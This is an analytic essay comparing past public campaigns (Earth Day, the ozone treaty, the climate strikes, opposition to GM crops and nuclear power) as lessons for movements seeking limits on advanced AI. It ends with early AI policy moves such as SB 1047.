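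The comparison between the two events is imperfect, because by 1990 Congress had already dealt with the most visible pollution and industry was better prepared. Still, AI campaigns that rely on advertising and pledges more closely resemble the 1990 event, while PauseAI and Humans in Control have local groups, which are more like those of 1970.

### Which laws came first

The US government had begun acting on the environment before Earth Day, which people often credit with the American environmental laws of the 1970s. The dates below show this, and most of them come from *The Birth of EPA* (Lewis, 1985).

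| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1963–67 | Congress passes a series of air pollution laws, which officials barely enforce |
| 1 January 1970 | President Nixon signs a law requiring federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects |
| 10 February | Nixon announces a 37-point environmental programme |
| 15 April | A presidential commission recommends an independent environmental agency |
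| **22 April** | **Earth Day** |
| 9 July | Nixon sends Congress his plan for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
| 2 December | The EPA opens |
| 31 December | Nixon signs a much stronger Clean Air Act |
| 1972–73 | Congress passes the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act |

Earth Day can't have caused the events in the table that came before it, and the EPA might well have been created without it. The best case for its influence is the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required carmakers to cut two major pollutants by 90% by 1975, a far stricter requirement than any in the laws of the 1960s.

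Nixon had little interest in the environment. The history magazine Distillations quotes him telling an aide to "just keep me out of trouble on environmental issues". But his staff thought the issue could win votes, and Edmund Muskie, a likely opponent in the 1972 election, was the Senate's leading voice on pollution. Nixon signed strong environmental laws because both parties wanted the same voters. Humans in Control hopes roughly the same thing will happen with AI in 2028.

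*Earth Day Recollections* (Whitaker, 1988), by one of Nixon's environmental advisers, reports the White House's own polls. The share of Americans who thought protecting the environment was important rose from 1% in May 1969 to 25% in May 1971. The pollsters must have asked people to name issues, since far more than 1% would have said yes if asked directly whether the environment was important. The share of people who name an issue can therefore multiply within two years, but polls that far apart can't separate the effect of Earth Day from that of other news, such as the fire on Ohio's polluted Cuyahoga River in June 1969.

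Support also depended on the price. Three quarters of the public would accept small price rises to control pollution, but six in ten opposed large ones. Whitaker complains that Congress ignored this reluctance and set deadlines nobody could meet, and Congress did have to postpone the car standards. Even so, the standards led carmakers to fit catalytic converters in most new American cars by 1975. Campaigners who want to ban superintelligence until it is safe similarly hope that a legal limit will make companies look harder for a solution.

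### Rain on 22 April 1970

In *Every Day is Earth Day*, Hungerman and Moorthy (2021) estimated Earth Day's local effects by comparing places that had unusually wet or dry weather that day. Others have used weather to estimate the effects of the Tea Party rallies.

In surveys between 1977 and 1993, people who had been under 20 on Earth Day were more opposed to environmental spending if they lived where more rain had fallen that day. One extra millimetre of rain had about the same effect on opinion as being a year older. The wetter places also had more carbon monoxide in the air over the next two decades. For a typical difference in rainfall, the extra pollution was about 4% of the overall fall in carbon monoxide in that time. Babies born in the wetter places 10 to 20 years after Earth Day were more likely to have congenital abnormalities.

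Rain on other days that April generally had no effect, and neither did rain on 22 April in other years, which makes it much more likely that the Earth Day events themselves mattered. The result for babies is harder to believe. Ten millimetres of extra rain would raise the rate of abnormalities by 0.3 percentage points, an increase of nearly a third on a base rate of about 1% of births. Rain at Earth Day events is unlikely to have caused such a large increase a decade later, and the economists found no clear effect on birth weight. They also had little direct evidence that rain reduced attendance. One of their two sources was a 1973 survey in which only 48 young people recalled joining a protest in 1970.

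This method also cannot measure Earth Day's effect on national law, since the Clean Air Act applied to both rainy and dry counties. The results do support Rome's view that the day mattered most for the young, because the effect on opinion was strongest among people who were at school at the time. Team Human's youngest viewers may therefore be more valuable than their lack of a vote suggests, but only if the campaign can wait ten years for them.

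### The claim of one billion participants

EARTHDAY.ORG, which coordinates the modern Earth Day, says more than a billion people take part each year. If that figure is right, Earth Day would be the nearest precedent for a campaign that reaches a billion people about AI.

In 2011, Earth Day's organisers were trying to collect a billion online pledges of "acts of green", and National Geographic (2011) reported that they were just over a tenth of the way there. Their president, Kathleen Rogers, hoped to show that one in seven people had taken an action. A billion pledges wouldn't have shown that, because one person can make several.

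The following year, the organisers announced *1 Billion People Participate in Earth Day in 192 Countries* (2012) the day after Earth Day. They did not explain how they reached the total, and the next largest number in the announcement was one million Iraqi students. PR Newswire's *More Than 1 Billion People Will Be Involved in Earth Day* (2016) gave the same figure 18 days before the event. In The Star's *On Earth Day today, let's go the distance for the environment* (2022), Rogers says only that "we believe" more than a billion take part. The total has hardly changed since 2012, although the world's population has grown by about a billion, which suggests that the figure is not based on a count.

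The organisers do publish other numbers. These come from their *Annual Report 2021* (2022), which covers a pandemic year:

| What the organisers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Potential audience for media coverage | 5.8 billion |
| Social media reach of #EarthDay | 584.6 million |
| Participants in World Cleanup Day, in September | 12 million |
| Viewers of the live online event | 5.4 million |
| Volunteer corps | 14,401 |

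The organisers also claim that more than 450 million people joined their campaign for climate education, but they seem to have counted all the members of about 540 organisations that signed up. They could reach a billion in the same way by counting every pupil at every school that marks Earth Day.

Outsiders have not been able to verify the one billion figure either. CPNN's *Earth Day around the World* (2017), a survey by a small peace-news site, found events in all fifty American states but very few in Africa. A web search would miss many school lessons in other languages, so the true total could still be in the tens or even hundreds of millions. Yet the World Economic Forum's *Climate Action and Waste Reduction* (2026) repeats the one billion figure as fact. An AI campaign could probably make a similar claim without being challenged, but legislators could safely ignore it.

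Recent Earth Days have also not been followed by laws comparable to those that followed the 1970 event. In 2024 the organisers campaigned for a plastics treaty, and their *Earth Day 2024 Report* (2024) claims more than 10,500 media mentions. A march they helped to organise near the negotiations in Ottawa drew just over 2,000 people. Talks in Geneva in August 2025 ended without a treaty.

### From spray cans to the Montreal Protocol

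The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, would drift upwards and destroy the layer. The two chemists then called a press conference and asked for a boycott and ban of CFC sprays (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). They said that losing 10% of the ozone could cause 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the US.

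American demand for aerosol sprays fell by more than half within a few years. The industry paid for full-page advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine suggested that Rowland and Molina were working for the KGB. But SC Johnson, a maker of household sprays, sold products without CFCs and advertised against its rivals. By the time federal agencies banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978, almost every American company had already given them up.

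Shoppers achieved this without the usual difficulties of collective action. They didn't have to join anything, the alternatives cost less, and every can they didn't buy reduced a producer's sales.

The boycott did not save the ozone layer, because most of Europe kept its CFC sprays, and refrigeration, foam and electronics used more of the gases. *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Hammitt, 2009) describes the national spray-can bans as inadequate. In March 1985, governments agreed on the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research but not to specific cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had thinned dramatically every spring since at least 1981.

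Campaigners became active again, and schoolchildren confronted McDonald's over its foam packaging, but producers now mattered more than shoppers. According to *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000), American manufacturers came to support a treaty because they expected stricter rules at home anyway and did not want foreign rivals to escape them. DuPont and other companies could also sell substitutes for CFCs. In 1987, experts working with the EPA estimated that these substitutes would cost three to five times as much as CFCs. CFCs cost less than $2 a kilogram, so many buyers could afford the increase.

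Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. The negotiators included a rule that let two thirds of the members speed up the cuts for everyone without a new treaty. Governments used this rule to bring in a complete phase-out by 1996, and they created a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs. These later decisions did more for the ozone layer than the original promise to halve CFC use, though few voters followed them.

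| Group | Main contribution | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | Identified the danger, called for the boycott, discovered the ozone hole | 1974–85 |
| Public | Stopped buying CFC sprays and made the American ban easy to pass | 1974–78 |
| Producers | Fought controls, then backed a treaty and sold substitutes | 1975 onwards |
| Diplomats | Wrote a treaty that governments could tighten, and paid poorer countries to comply | 1985 onwards |

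The public's early contribution had later effects because the American ban pushed companies to develop substitutes and gave them a reason to want the same rules abroad. This is a good argument for national AI laws even when a treaty looks far off.

Self-interest accounts for much of the rest of the ozone treaty's success. The Senate approved that treaty unanimously in 1988, but in 1997 it voted 95 to 0 against the likely terms of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Sunstein's article *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) argues that American leaders expected the ozone treaty to save many American lives at a modest price, and expected Kyoto to cost the country more than it gained.

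AI companies share one of DuPont's motives. If they have to accept limits in the US, they will want their Chinese rivals to face the same ones. But nobody has a safe substitute for superintelligence to sell, unless weaker systems turn out to be nearly as profitable. A consumer boycott would also be harder, because the companies trying to build superintelligence sell ordinary chatbots, and people who give those up have no cheaper product to switch to, unlike people who gave up CFC sprays.

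Team Human also lists smallpox among the problems that countries solved with the backing of ordinary people, but public pressure had almost nothing to do with its eradication. A Soviet health official, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed global eradication to the World Health Organization in 1958. From 1967, teams in the affected countries tracked down outbreaks and vaccinated the people around them, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Millions of people helped by reporting cases and accepting the vaccine, but they did not campaign for the programme. Some of the largest protests about smallpox opposed vaccination, including a march of tens of thousands in the English city of Leicester in 1885. Smallpox eradication is a good example of cooperation between Cold War rivals, but nobody made money from the virus or wanted it to keep spreading.

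### The climate strikes of 2019

The school climate strikes are the strongest recent test of mass participation. They began in August 2018, when Greta Thunberg, then 15, sat outside the Swedish parliament instead of going to school. Organisers counted 7.6 million people at strikes and marches around the world between 20 and 27 September 2019.

| Place | Organisers' count | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
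| World, 20–27 September | 7.6 million | 0.1% |
| Germany, 20 September | 1.4 million | 1.7% |
| Italy, 27 September | Over 1 million | 1.7% |
| Canada, Montreal march alone | 500,000 | 1.3% |
| New Zealand, 27 September | 170,000 | 3.5% |

These counts may be too high. In New York, organisers claimed 250,000 people, while city officials estimated about 60,000. Even a quarter of the worldwide total would be nearly two thousand times the turnout at PauseAI's largest rally.

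The best evidence about the strikes' effects comes from Germany. Marc Fabel and colleagues combined records of nearly 4,000 protests with location data from mobile phones. They found that the Green Party won more votes in areas with stronger participation, both in 2019 and afterwards. Most strikers were too young to vote, but their parents seem to have picked up some of their views, and local newspapers wrote more about the environment. Green-leaning areas hold more climate protests, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers corrected for this difference.

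Johannes Brehm and Henri Gruhl compared Germans who answered a survey shortly before a climate protest with others who answered shortly after one. Concern about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher after protests, and they found no group in which it clearly fell. That is a small effect, though many Germans were already worried. The Greens' electoral gains did not last. They won 20.5% of the German vote in the European election of May 2019, nearly double their previous share, but only 11.9% in 2024.

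Several laws followed the strikes, and in each case something else was also pushing governments forward:

- **Germany:** The cabinet agreed on a climate package on the very day that 1.4 million people marched. It set an opening carbon price of €10 a tonne on heating and transport fuels, which the strikers thought pitiful, and politicians raised it to €25 before it took effect.
- **European Union:** The European Commission announced its Green Deal that December, and a 2021 law made net-zero emissions by 2050 a binding target. The Greens had gained seats in the European Parliament, but many governments already supported the target.
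- **Britain:** Waging Nonviolence credits Extinction Rebellion's protests with getting Parliament to speak of a "climate emergency". That declaration had no legal force. Parliament did adopt a binding net-zero target in June 2019, on the advice of experts whom ministers had consulted before Extinction Rebellion's first protest.
- **New Zealand:** Parliament passed the Zero Carbon Act six weeks after the September march, with support from both main parties. The government had introduced the bill in May.

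Young Germans then won more in court than they had by protesting. Several activists, including the strike organiser Luisa Neubauer, challenged the new climate law, which the marches had helped to bring about, as too weak. In 2021 the constitutional court ruled that the law left too much of the burden of cutting emissions to later generations. Within months, the government raised its target for cutting emissions by 2030 from 55% to 65% and moved its net-zero date from 2050 to 2045.

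Governments later weakened climate policies even though the movement had reached 3.5% of the population. The pandemic stopped mass gatherings in March 2020, and the movement never regained its size. Energy prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and voters began to notice what climate policy cost them. Germany loosened its climate rules for individual economic sectors in 2024. In 2025, Canada dropped its carbon charge on consumers, and the US Congress cut many of the clean energy subsidies it had passed three years earlier. New Zealand lifted its ban on new offshore oil and gas exploration the same year and decided to weaken its methane target.

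The retreat is only partial, since the net-zero targets of Germany, the EU and New Zealand remain in place. The strikers also had a harder task than the ozone campaigners, because fossil fuels are used throughout the economy.

A pause on AI may be less able to survive a retreat like this than climate policy is. Each extra tonne of carbon does a little more damage, so a country that weakens its climate policy for one parliamentary term can partly make up for it later. But if a country lifted a ban on superintelligence for one term, a company might have enough time to build it.

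## Genetically modified crops and nuclear power

Public opposition has kept genetically modified (GM) crops and nuclear power out of some rich countries for decades. European governments stopped approving GM crops in the late 1990s, and several countries gave up nuclear power or never started using it. Yet American farmers planted GM crops on a huge scale and France built dozens of reactors, although both countries also had protesters.

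### How Europe stopped approving modified crops

Scientists make a GM crop by inserting genes, often from another species, that give the plant a new trait such as resistance to weedkiller. In late 1996, GM soybeans from the American company Monsanto reached European ports mixed with ordinary beans, so shoppers couldn't tell which foods contained them. In March of that year, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught mad cow disease from beef, after years of saying beef was safe. GM crops had nothing to do with the disease, but the public now had good reason to doubt officials who vouched for a new food.

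In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a scientist in Scotland, said on television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, later judged the experiment flawed, but by then newspapers were writing about "Frankenstein food".

Supermarkets reacted faster than governments. The frozen-food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and its larger rivals soon followed. The Nation's *The Politics of Food* reports that American soy exports to Europe fell from $2.1 billion in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 1999, and that Deutsche Bank urged investors to get out of agricultural biotechnology. Soybean prices fell by more than a third in those years, so the volume of exports dropped much less than their value. Investors still had reason to worry, because shoppers had turned against GM food before most of it reached the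 market.

A company that wanted to sell a GM crop in the EU applied through one member country. If other countries objected, all the governments voted. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM products. They had 30 of the 87 votes, and 26 were enough to deny a product the majority it needed. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could legally approve a product when governments were deadlocked, but it was unwilling to defy them. The EU approved no new GM crop between 1998 and 2004, even though no law prohibited approvals. Several countries also banned varieties the EU had already approved.

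The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. Three years later a WTO panel ruled that the EU had caused undue delay and that the national bans lacked proper risk assessments. It did not rule on whether GM crops were safe. The complaint did not challenge GM labels. The Nation's *A High-Level Food Fight* had warned of a European revolt if the WTO struck them down.

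The ruling changed little because approvals had already resumed in May 2004, starting with a type of sweetcorn for import. Since 2015, EU countries have been able to ban GM cultivation without showing that a crop is dangerous, and more than half have done so. The only GM crop grown in Europe is a type of maize, mostly in Spain. But Europe imports millions of tonnes of GM soy each year as animal feed. The resulting meat and milk need no label, and the boycott worked only where shoppers could tell that a product involved GM crops.

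### Why American activists achieved less

People often attribute the difference to European food culture. Schurman and Munro (2006) point out in *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks* that the movement began in the US, about thirty years earlier, when the technology was new. American activists achieved less despite their head start.

*Activism and the new agricultural biotechnologies* (Schurman and Munro, 2010) introduces their book on the campaign, *Fighting for the Future of Food*, which explains the result partly by how companies in each place sold food. A few supermarket chains dominated British grocery shopping, sold many products under their own names and competed on reputation. Once activists had persuaded one chain that GM ingredients threatened its brand, the others had a reason to follow. American retailing was more fragmented, and shops relied more on manufacturers' brands, so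 activists had no equivalent target.

American shoppers also had less information. The Nation's *Food Fight Comes to America* notes that the Food and Drug Administration had opposed mandatory labelling and safety testing since 1992. American farmers also wanted the crops. According to The New Atlantis' *European and American Views on Genetically Modified Foods*, these farmers were under pressure to plough less to protect their soil, and weedkiller-resistant crops gave them a cheap way to control weeds without ploughing. European farmers, who traditionally ploughed heavily, had less use for the crops.

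By about 2000, GM seed accounted for over half of American soybeans and more than 70% of cotton, according to *More than a Food Fight* in Issues in Science and Technology. A ban would therefore have taken seed away from many American farmers but almost no European ones.

The buyers' explanation is well supported, because American activists also won when they had a few large buyers to press. McDonald's and other companies told suppliers that they didn't want GM potatoes, and Monsanto withdrew its variety in 2001. In 2004 it shelved GM wheat, largely because customers in Europe and Japan threatened to buy elsewhere. But concentrated buyers don't always side with activists. Two British supermarket chains began selling a clearly labelled GM tomato paste in 1996, and it sold well until the food scares.

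### Europe's new rules on gene editing

Newer methods can edit a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the strict GM rules also covered these plants. The EU relaxed that position on 17 June 2026, when its parliament adopted a law that divides gene-edited plants into two categories (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026).

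Plants in the first category have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials verify this, the law treats them like ordinary plants. Plants with more complex changes still need a risk assessment and authorisation. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* reports that plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides can't enter the first category, and that the rules apply from 2028, two years after the law takes effect.

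ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that 30 food and farming organisations support the regulation, which was approved after more than eight years of negotiations. Opponents quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) think Parliament failed to protect consumers, farmers and plant breeders. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, regret that the regulation offers no similar route for farm animals or microorganisms.

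The crops that started the dispute are still under the old rules, so European activists have kept most of what they won for more than 25 years. That is far longer than most climate policies have lasted without being weakened.

### Nuclear protest in four democracies

Nuclear power had many of the same opponents as genetically modified crops, but governments had invested far more in it. Most rich countries wanted reactors after oil prices soared in 1973. Protesters in France, Sweden, West Germany and the US used similar arguments, but their results varied widely.

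In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, Kitschelt (1986) attributed the differences to how easily outsiders could get their demands into each country's political system, through parties, legislatures or referendums, and to how well each state could carry out the policies it adopted.

| Country | Open to outside demands? | Able to carry out policy? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
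| Sweden | Yes | Yes | A 1980 referendum, then a promise to close all reactors by 2010 |
| United States | Yes | No | Hearings and lawsuits caused delays, and utilities cancelled over 100 planned reactors |
| West Germany | No | No | Site occupations and lawsuits held up construction |
| France | No | Yes | Almost no change |

Kitschelt expected protesters to work through official channels in the open systems and to confront the authorities in the closed ones. A weak state could then lose control of its programme without changing its policy, because local officials, courts and companies could all slow the programme down.

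The scheme is hard to test because each of its four categories contains only one country. James Jasper's *Nuclear Politics* (1990) compared France, Sweden and the US and put more weight on arguments among officials and politicians. The three countries had fairly similar programmes and protest movements until the mid-1970s. Then engineers who believed in the technology won the argument inside the French state, while American utilities looked harder at costs. In Sweden, the anti-nuclear Centre Party brought moral objections into government when its leader became prime minister in 1976. Jasper thought that institutions influenced these choices, and that the choices had just as much influence on later institutions.

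Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* reports that France imported 75% of its energy and West Germany 58%. Both had a strong reason to build reactors, yet their debates went in different directions, which suggests that dependence on imported energy doesn't explain the difference.

### A comparison of eighteen countries

The political scientist Felix Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, tested these ideas on 18 rich democracies before the Chernobyl accident. For each country he counted the reactors that planners had intended to build or keep running, and calculated the share that never opened or had to close:

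Programme reduction = reactors prevented or closed ÷ reactors originally intended

He excluded closures for purely technical or economic reasons. Divided political elites were associated with larger reductions more consistently than anything else he measured. Hostile public opinion also mattered, but the strength of the protest movement had no statistically significant effect. France had one of the worst results despite having one of the strongest movements, while the Netherlands stopped three planned reactors with only a moderate one.

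Stopping a country's first reactor was also easier than ending an established programme. Denmark's prime minister learned from polls in August 1976 that the public was strongly opposed, and his government dropped its plans. In Ireland, about 15,000 people attended a festival near a proposed site in 1978. Two years later the main opposition party withdrew its support for nuclear power, and the government postponed the plant and never built it. Austria had already built its first plant when 50.47% of voters in a 1978 referendum rejected opening it.

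Kolb found that open institutions made a clear difference only when he excluded the four countries where protesters were trying to prevent a first reactor. He and Kitschelt also classified some countries differently. Kolb scored Germany as one of the most open systems because he counted federalism and strong courts as ways for protesters to influence policy, whereas Kitschelt called it closed. They agree on the more important point, that German protesters could obstruct construction.

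Eighteen countries are too few to separate causes that tend to occur together, and protest may itself have divided the politicians. Even so, the results are a reason not to judge a campaign about AI mainly by the size of its marches, because a movement that splits a governing party could achieve more than a larger one that leaves every party united.

In February 1975 several hundred German protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in the south-west, and thousands returned after police removed them. Huge clashes at Brokdorf in late 1976 made nuclear power a national issue and divided both governing parties. In 1977 courts suspended construction at four sites, and between July 1977 and July 1982 the authorities issued no construction licences for new plants. In France, by contrast, 40,000 to 60,000 people marched on the reactor at Malville in July 1977, but the protest turned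 violent, the movement lost much of its support, and the government continued with its plans.

### Costs and accidents

Some economists think that nuclear power failed mainly because it cost too much. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Electricity demand had grown more slowly than utilities expected, and high interest rates made slow projects very expensive.

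Kolb replies that protest caused part of the cost. He cites an estimate that electricity from German reactors would have cost 6.1 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour, instead of 14.7, without court delays and changes to safety requirements. Lawsuits permanently closed only one German plant, but they made the others slower to build and less attractive to investors. Some of the new safety requirements may have been worth their cost. French construction costs also rose, though less, even with little interference from protesters, which suggests that protest worsened nuclear power's already weak economics but was not the only cause.

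The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 released little radiation, but it gave American opponents a new way to block plants. Regulators began requiring workable evacuation plans, and in 1983 Suffolk County in New York refused to take part in the plan for the nearly finished Shoreham plant. The plant's owner spent about $6 billion on a reactor that never sold power commercially. In Sweden, the accident led to a 1980 referendum on nuclear power, but the country then started up six more reactors, doubling its total to twelve.

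The reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, in April 1986 was far worse. Italians then voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and Italy closed its last reactors by 1990. West Germany's Social Democrats, who had once supported nuclear power, committed themselves to ending it within ten years. France kept building reactors. The Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011 led Germany and Switzerland to abandon nuclear power, while China continued to expand it. An accident seems to change policy most where opponents already have political allies, which supports PauseAI's view that a movement should organise before the shock comes.

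### Germany's exit and the reversals elsewhere

Germany closed its last reactor almost half a century after the occupation at Wyhl. The Greens, which grew partly out of the anti-nuclear movement, entered national government with the Social Democrats in 1998. In June 2001 the government signed an agreement with the power companies to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, but reversed itself within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011 and temporarily shut the oldest ones. Two weeks later the Greens won enough votes in Baden-Württemberg, a conservative stronghold, to lead a German state for the first time. Parliament voted that June to close all the reactors by the end of 2022. The last three ran until April 2023 because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had caused an energy crisis.

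Several other governments have since moved the opposite way:

- **Taiwan:** It closed its last operating reactor in 2025. In a referendum on 28 November 2026, about 62% of voters supported ending the phase-out policy, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026).
- **Spain:** Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) expects the conservative parties that won the election in November to abandon plans to close the country's reactors, though voters had many other concerns.
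- **Switzerland:** It has lifted its ban on new plants, according to Power Technology's *Switzerland faces critical energy crossroads* (2026).
- **Belgium:** The government has stopped the dismantling of its reactors and wants to take them over from their owner, as Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Atomkraft* reports. Critics worry about safety and about the cost to taxpayers.

Changing nuclear policy does not by itself restart reactors. Taiwan's government will restart a reactor only if it is safe, there is a solution for the waste and society broadly agrees, according to ABC News' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026). The party behind the referendum argued that Taiwan needed the electricity for AI and chip factories. A political scientist interviewed for the article barely saw nuclear power discussed in the campaign and thought loyal opposition voters had decided the result.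 In World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026), former plant managers call a German restart feasible, but Germany has been dismantling its reactors for years, which makes reopening them steadily harder.

### The conditions that recur

The same few conditions appear in most of the successful campaigns, though no campaign needed all of them.

| Condition | GM crops in Europe | Nuclear power | Advanced AI |
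|---|---|---|---|
| A triggering accident | Mad cow disease, although GM crops did not cause it | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | Models have hacked companies, but there has been no comparable disaster |
| Places to block a project | Votes in the EU, national bans | Building permits, courts, referendums | Permits for data centres, controls on chips |
| Buyers who can refuse | Supermarkets with easy alternatives | Power companies | Businesses could refuse, but many want more AI |
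| Weak economics | Little benefit to shoppers | High costs, slow construction | Heavy spending, but strong demand |

AI campaigners can use the second condition most easily, as local opponents of data centres already do. The third is harder to use because people who use a chatbot would miss it, whereas GM soy gave shoppers no benefit they could notice, so supermarkets could replace it without losing customers. *Go Mobilize?*, an essay on what AI campaigners can learn from the GM protests, also doubts that pressure on companies would stop AI development, because AI developers care less about short-term profit than biotechnology firms did. It suggests allying with artists, who already have complaints about AI.

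A commenter on *Efficacy of AI Activism* warns that campaigners could draw the wrong lessons from these cases, since opponents of GM crops and nuclear power didn't face companies that could spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or politicians who saw the technology as uniquely important to national competitiveness. That is largely right about GM crops but less convincing about nuclear power. The French government treated nuclear power as a matter of national independence, although the protesters in France lost.

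The greatest difference between these technologies and AI may be geographic. Europe could keep GM crops out of its fields while other countries planted them, and Austria could refuse to open a reactor whatever France did. Both could get most of what their voters wanted without stopping the technology worldwide. But a European ban on superintelligence would protect Europeans very little if a company in America or China built it.

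### Did the campaigns cause harm?

Critics of both movements think the movements won the wrong policy. The critics have strong evidence on nuclear power. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha studied the reactors Germany closed after Fukushima and found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power. In a 2019 draft, they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. In the version published in 2022, they estimated the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths.

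Japan's shutdown after the same accident raised electricity prices, so people used less heating. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that this caused at least 1,280 deaths from cold between 2011 and 2014. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen calculated that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide by 2009. Even high estimates of the deaths from Chernobyl are far below that.

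Defenders of the German exit reply that it was part of a larger bargain. The government that negotiated it also guaranteed high prices for renewable electricity, which helped make solar panels cheap around the world. Renewables rose from about 17% of German electricity use in 2010 to more than half in 2023. This matters for judging the movement's overall effect, but it doesn't justify closing nuclear plants before coal plants, because Germany could have expanded renewables just as fast with the order reversed.

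The evidence on GM crops is more mixed. The US National Academies of Sciences concluded in 2016 that the GM foods on sale were no riskier to eat than conventional ones, so the fear that led supermarkets to remove them was probably mistaken. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies and found that GM crops had raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37% on average. But the gains were larger in poor countries, and the National Academies found no clear sign that GM crops had made American yields grow faster, so European farmers may not have lost much without them.

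The most serious accusation concerns Golden Rice, which scientists modified to supply vitamin A. A lack of this vitamin blinds and kills many children in poor countries. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that a decade's delay had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of life in India alone. Their estimate assumes that the rice was ready for farmers in the early 2000s. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover reply that breeders were still struggling to produce varieties with good yields, so activists don't deserve most of the blame. Opponents have since caused some delay. The Philippines approved the rice for planting in 2021, but a court withdrew the permit in 2024 after Greenpeace and a farmers' group sued.

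In both cases the public reacted more strongly to a vivid danger than to a larger but familiar one, such as coal smoke or malnutrition. A campaign about AI could make the same mistake, for example by delaying medical research to prevent a catastrophe that was never likely. AI campaigners answer that extinction is irreversible, whereas countries can reopen reactors or plant GM crops later. That is a good reason to accept some losses, though opponents of GM crops also warned of irreversible damage. How large a loss to accept still depends on how likely the catastrophe is.

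Expert opinion gives AI campaigners a better case than GM protesters had. charlieh943 notes in *Go Mobilize?* that Greenpeace and farmers led the GM protests, whereas in AI many researchers are themselves protesting. Researchers still disagree widely about the danger, but public concern about AI would not contradict a scientific consensus that it is safe.

Campaigners can also ask for narrower rules, which would do less harm if the campaigners turn out to be wrong. European law long treated a plant with one small genetic edit much like weedkiller-resistant soy, because the rules depended more on how breeders made a plant than on its traits. Many AI proposals would regulate systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Computing power is easier to measure than what a system can do, but such a limit could also stop a large model that only predicts the shapes of proteins.

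## What public concern has changed in AI policy

Public concern about AI jumped in 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, and governments began to act on advanced AI the same year. Almost every decision since then has followed a rise in concern, so the timing is weak evidence that concern caused it. More useful evidence includes who pressed for each decision, what reasons officials gave, and whether anyone other than the public also wanted it.

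### The first responses, in 2023

Eight days after scientists and company heads signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an international summit on AI safety. At Bletchley Park that November, countries signed a declaration on AI's biggest threats. Quartz reported that Sunak also secured a deal to vet companies' models before release. His government created what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The testing was voluntary, and Sunak did not plan to legislate.

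Two days before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order that made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had grown more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, much as Reagan had after *WarGames*. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

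The influence of experts and company heads explains these decisions better than voters' concern does. Sunak met the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in the week before the extinction statement. Voters were worried, but hardly any had organised, and PauseAI's first British protest that year drew two people.

### What California and New York passed

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill would have required their developers to have a safety plan, outside audits and a way to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

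The political arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill, and Hinton and Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it. After winning amendments, Anthropic thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The bill passed both houses comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models and could give people a false sense of security.

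Newsom could have cited a poll to justify either signing or vetoing the bill. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found 70% support among Californians that August. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% support after telling respondents it would create a new agency that could fine small start-ups. Most people evidently had no firm view of the bill, so Newsom risked little by siding with the companies.

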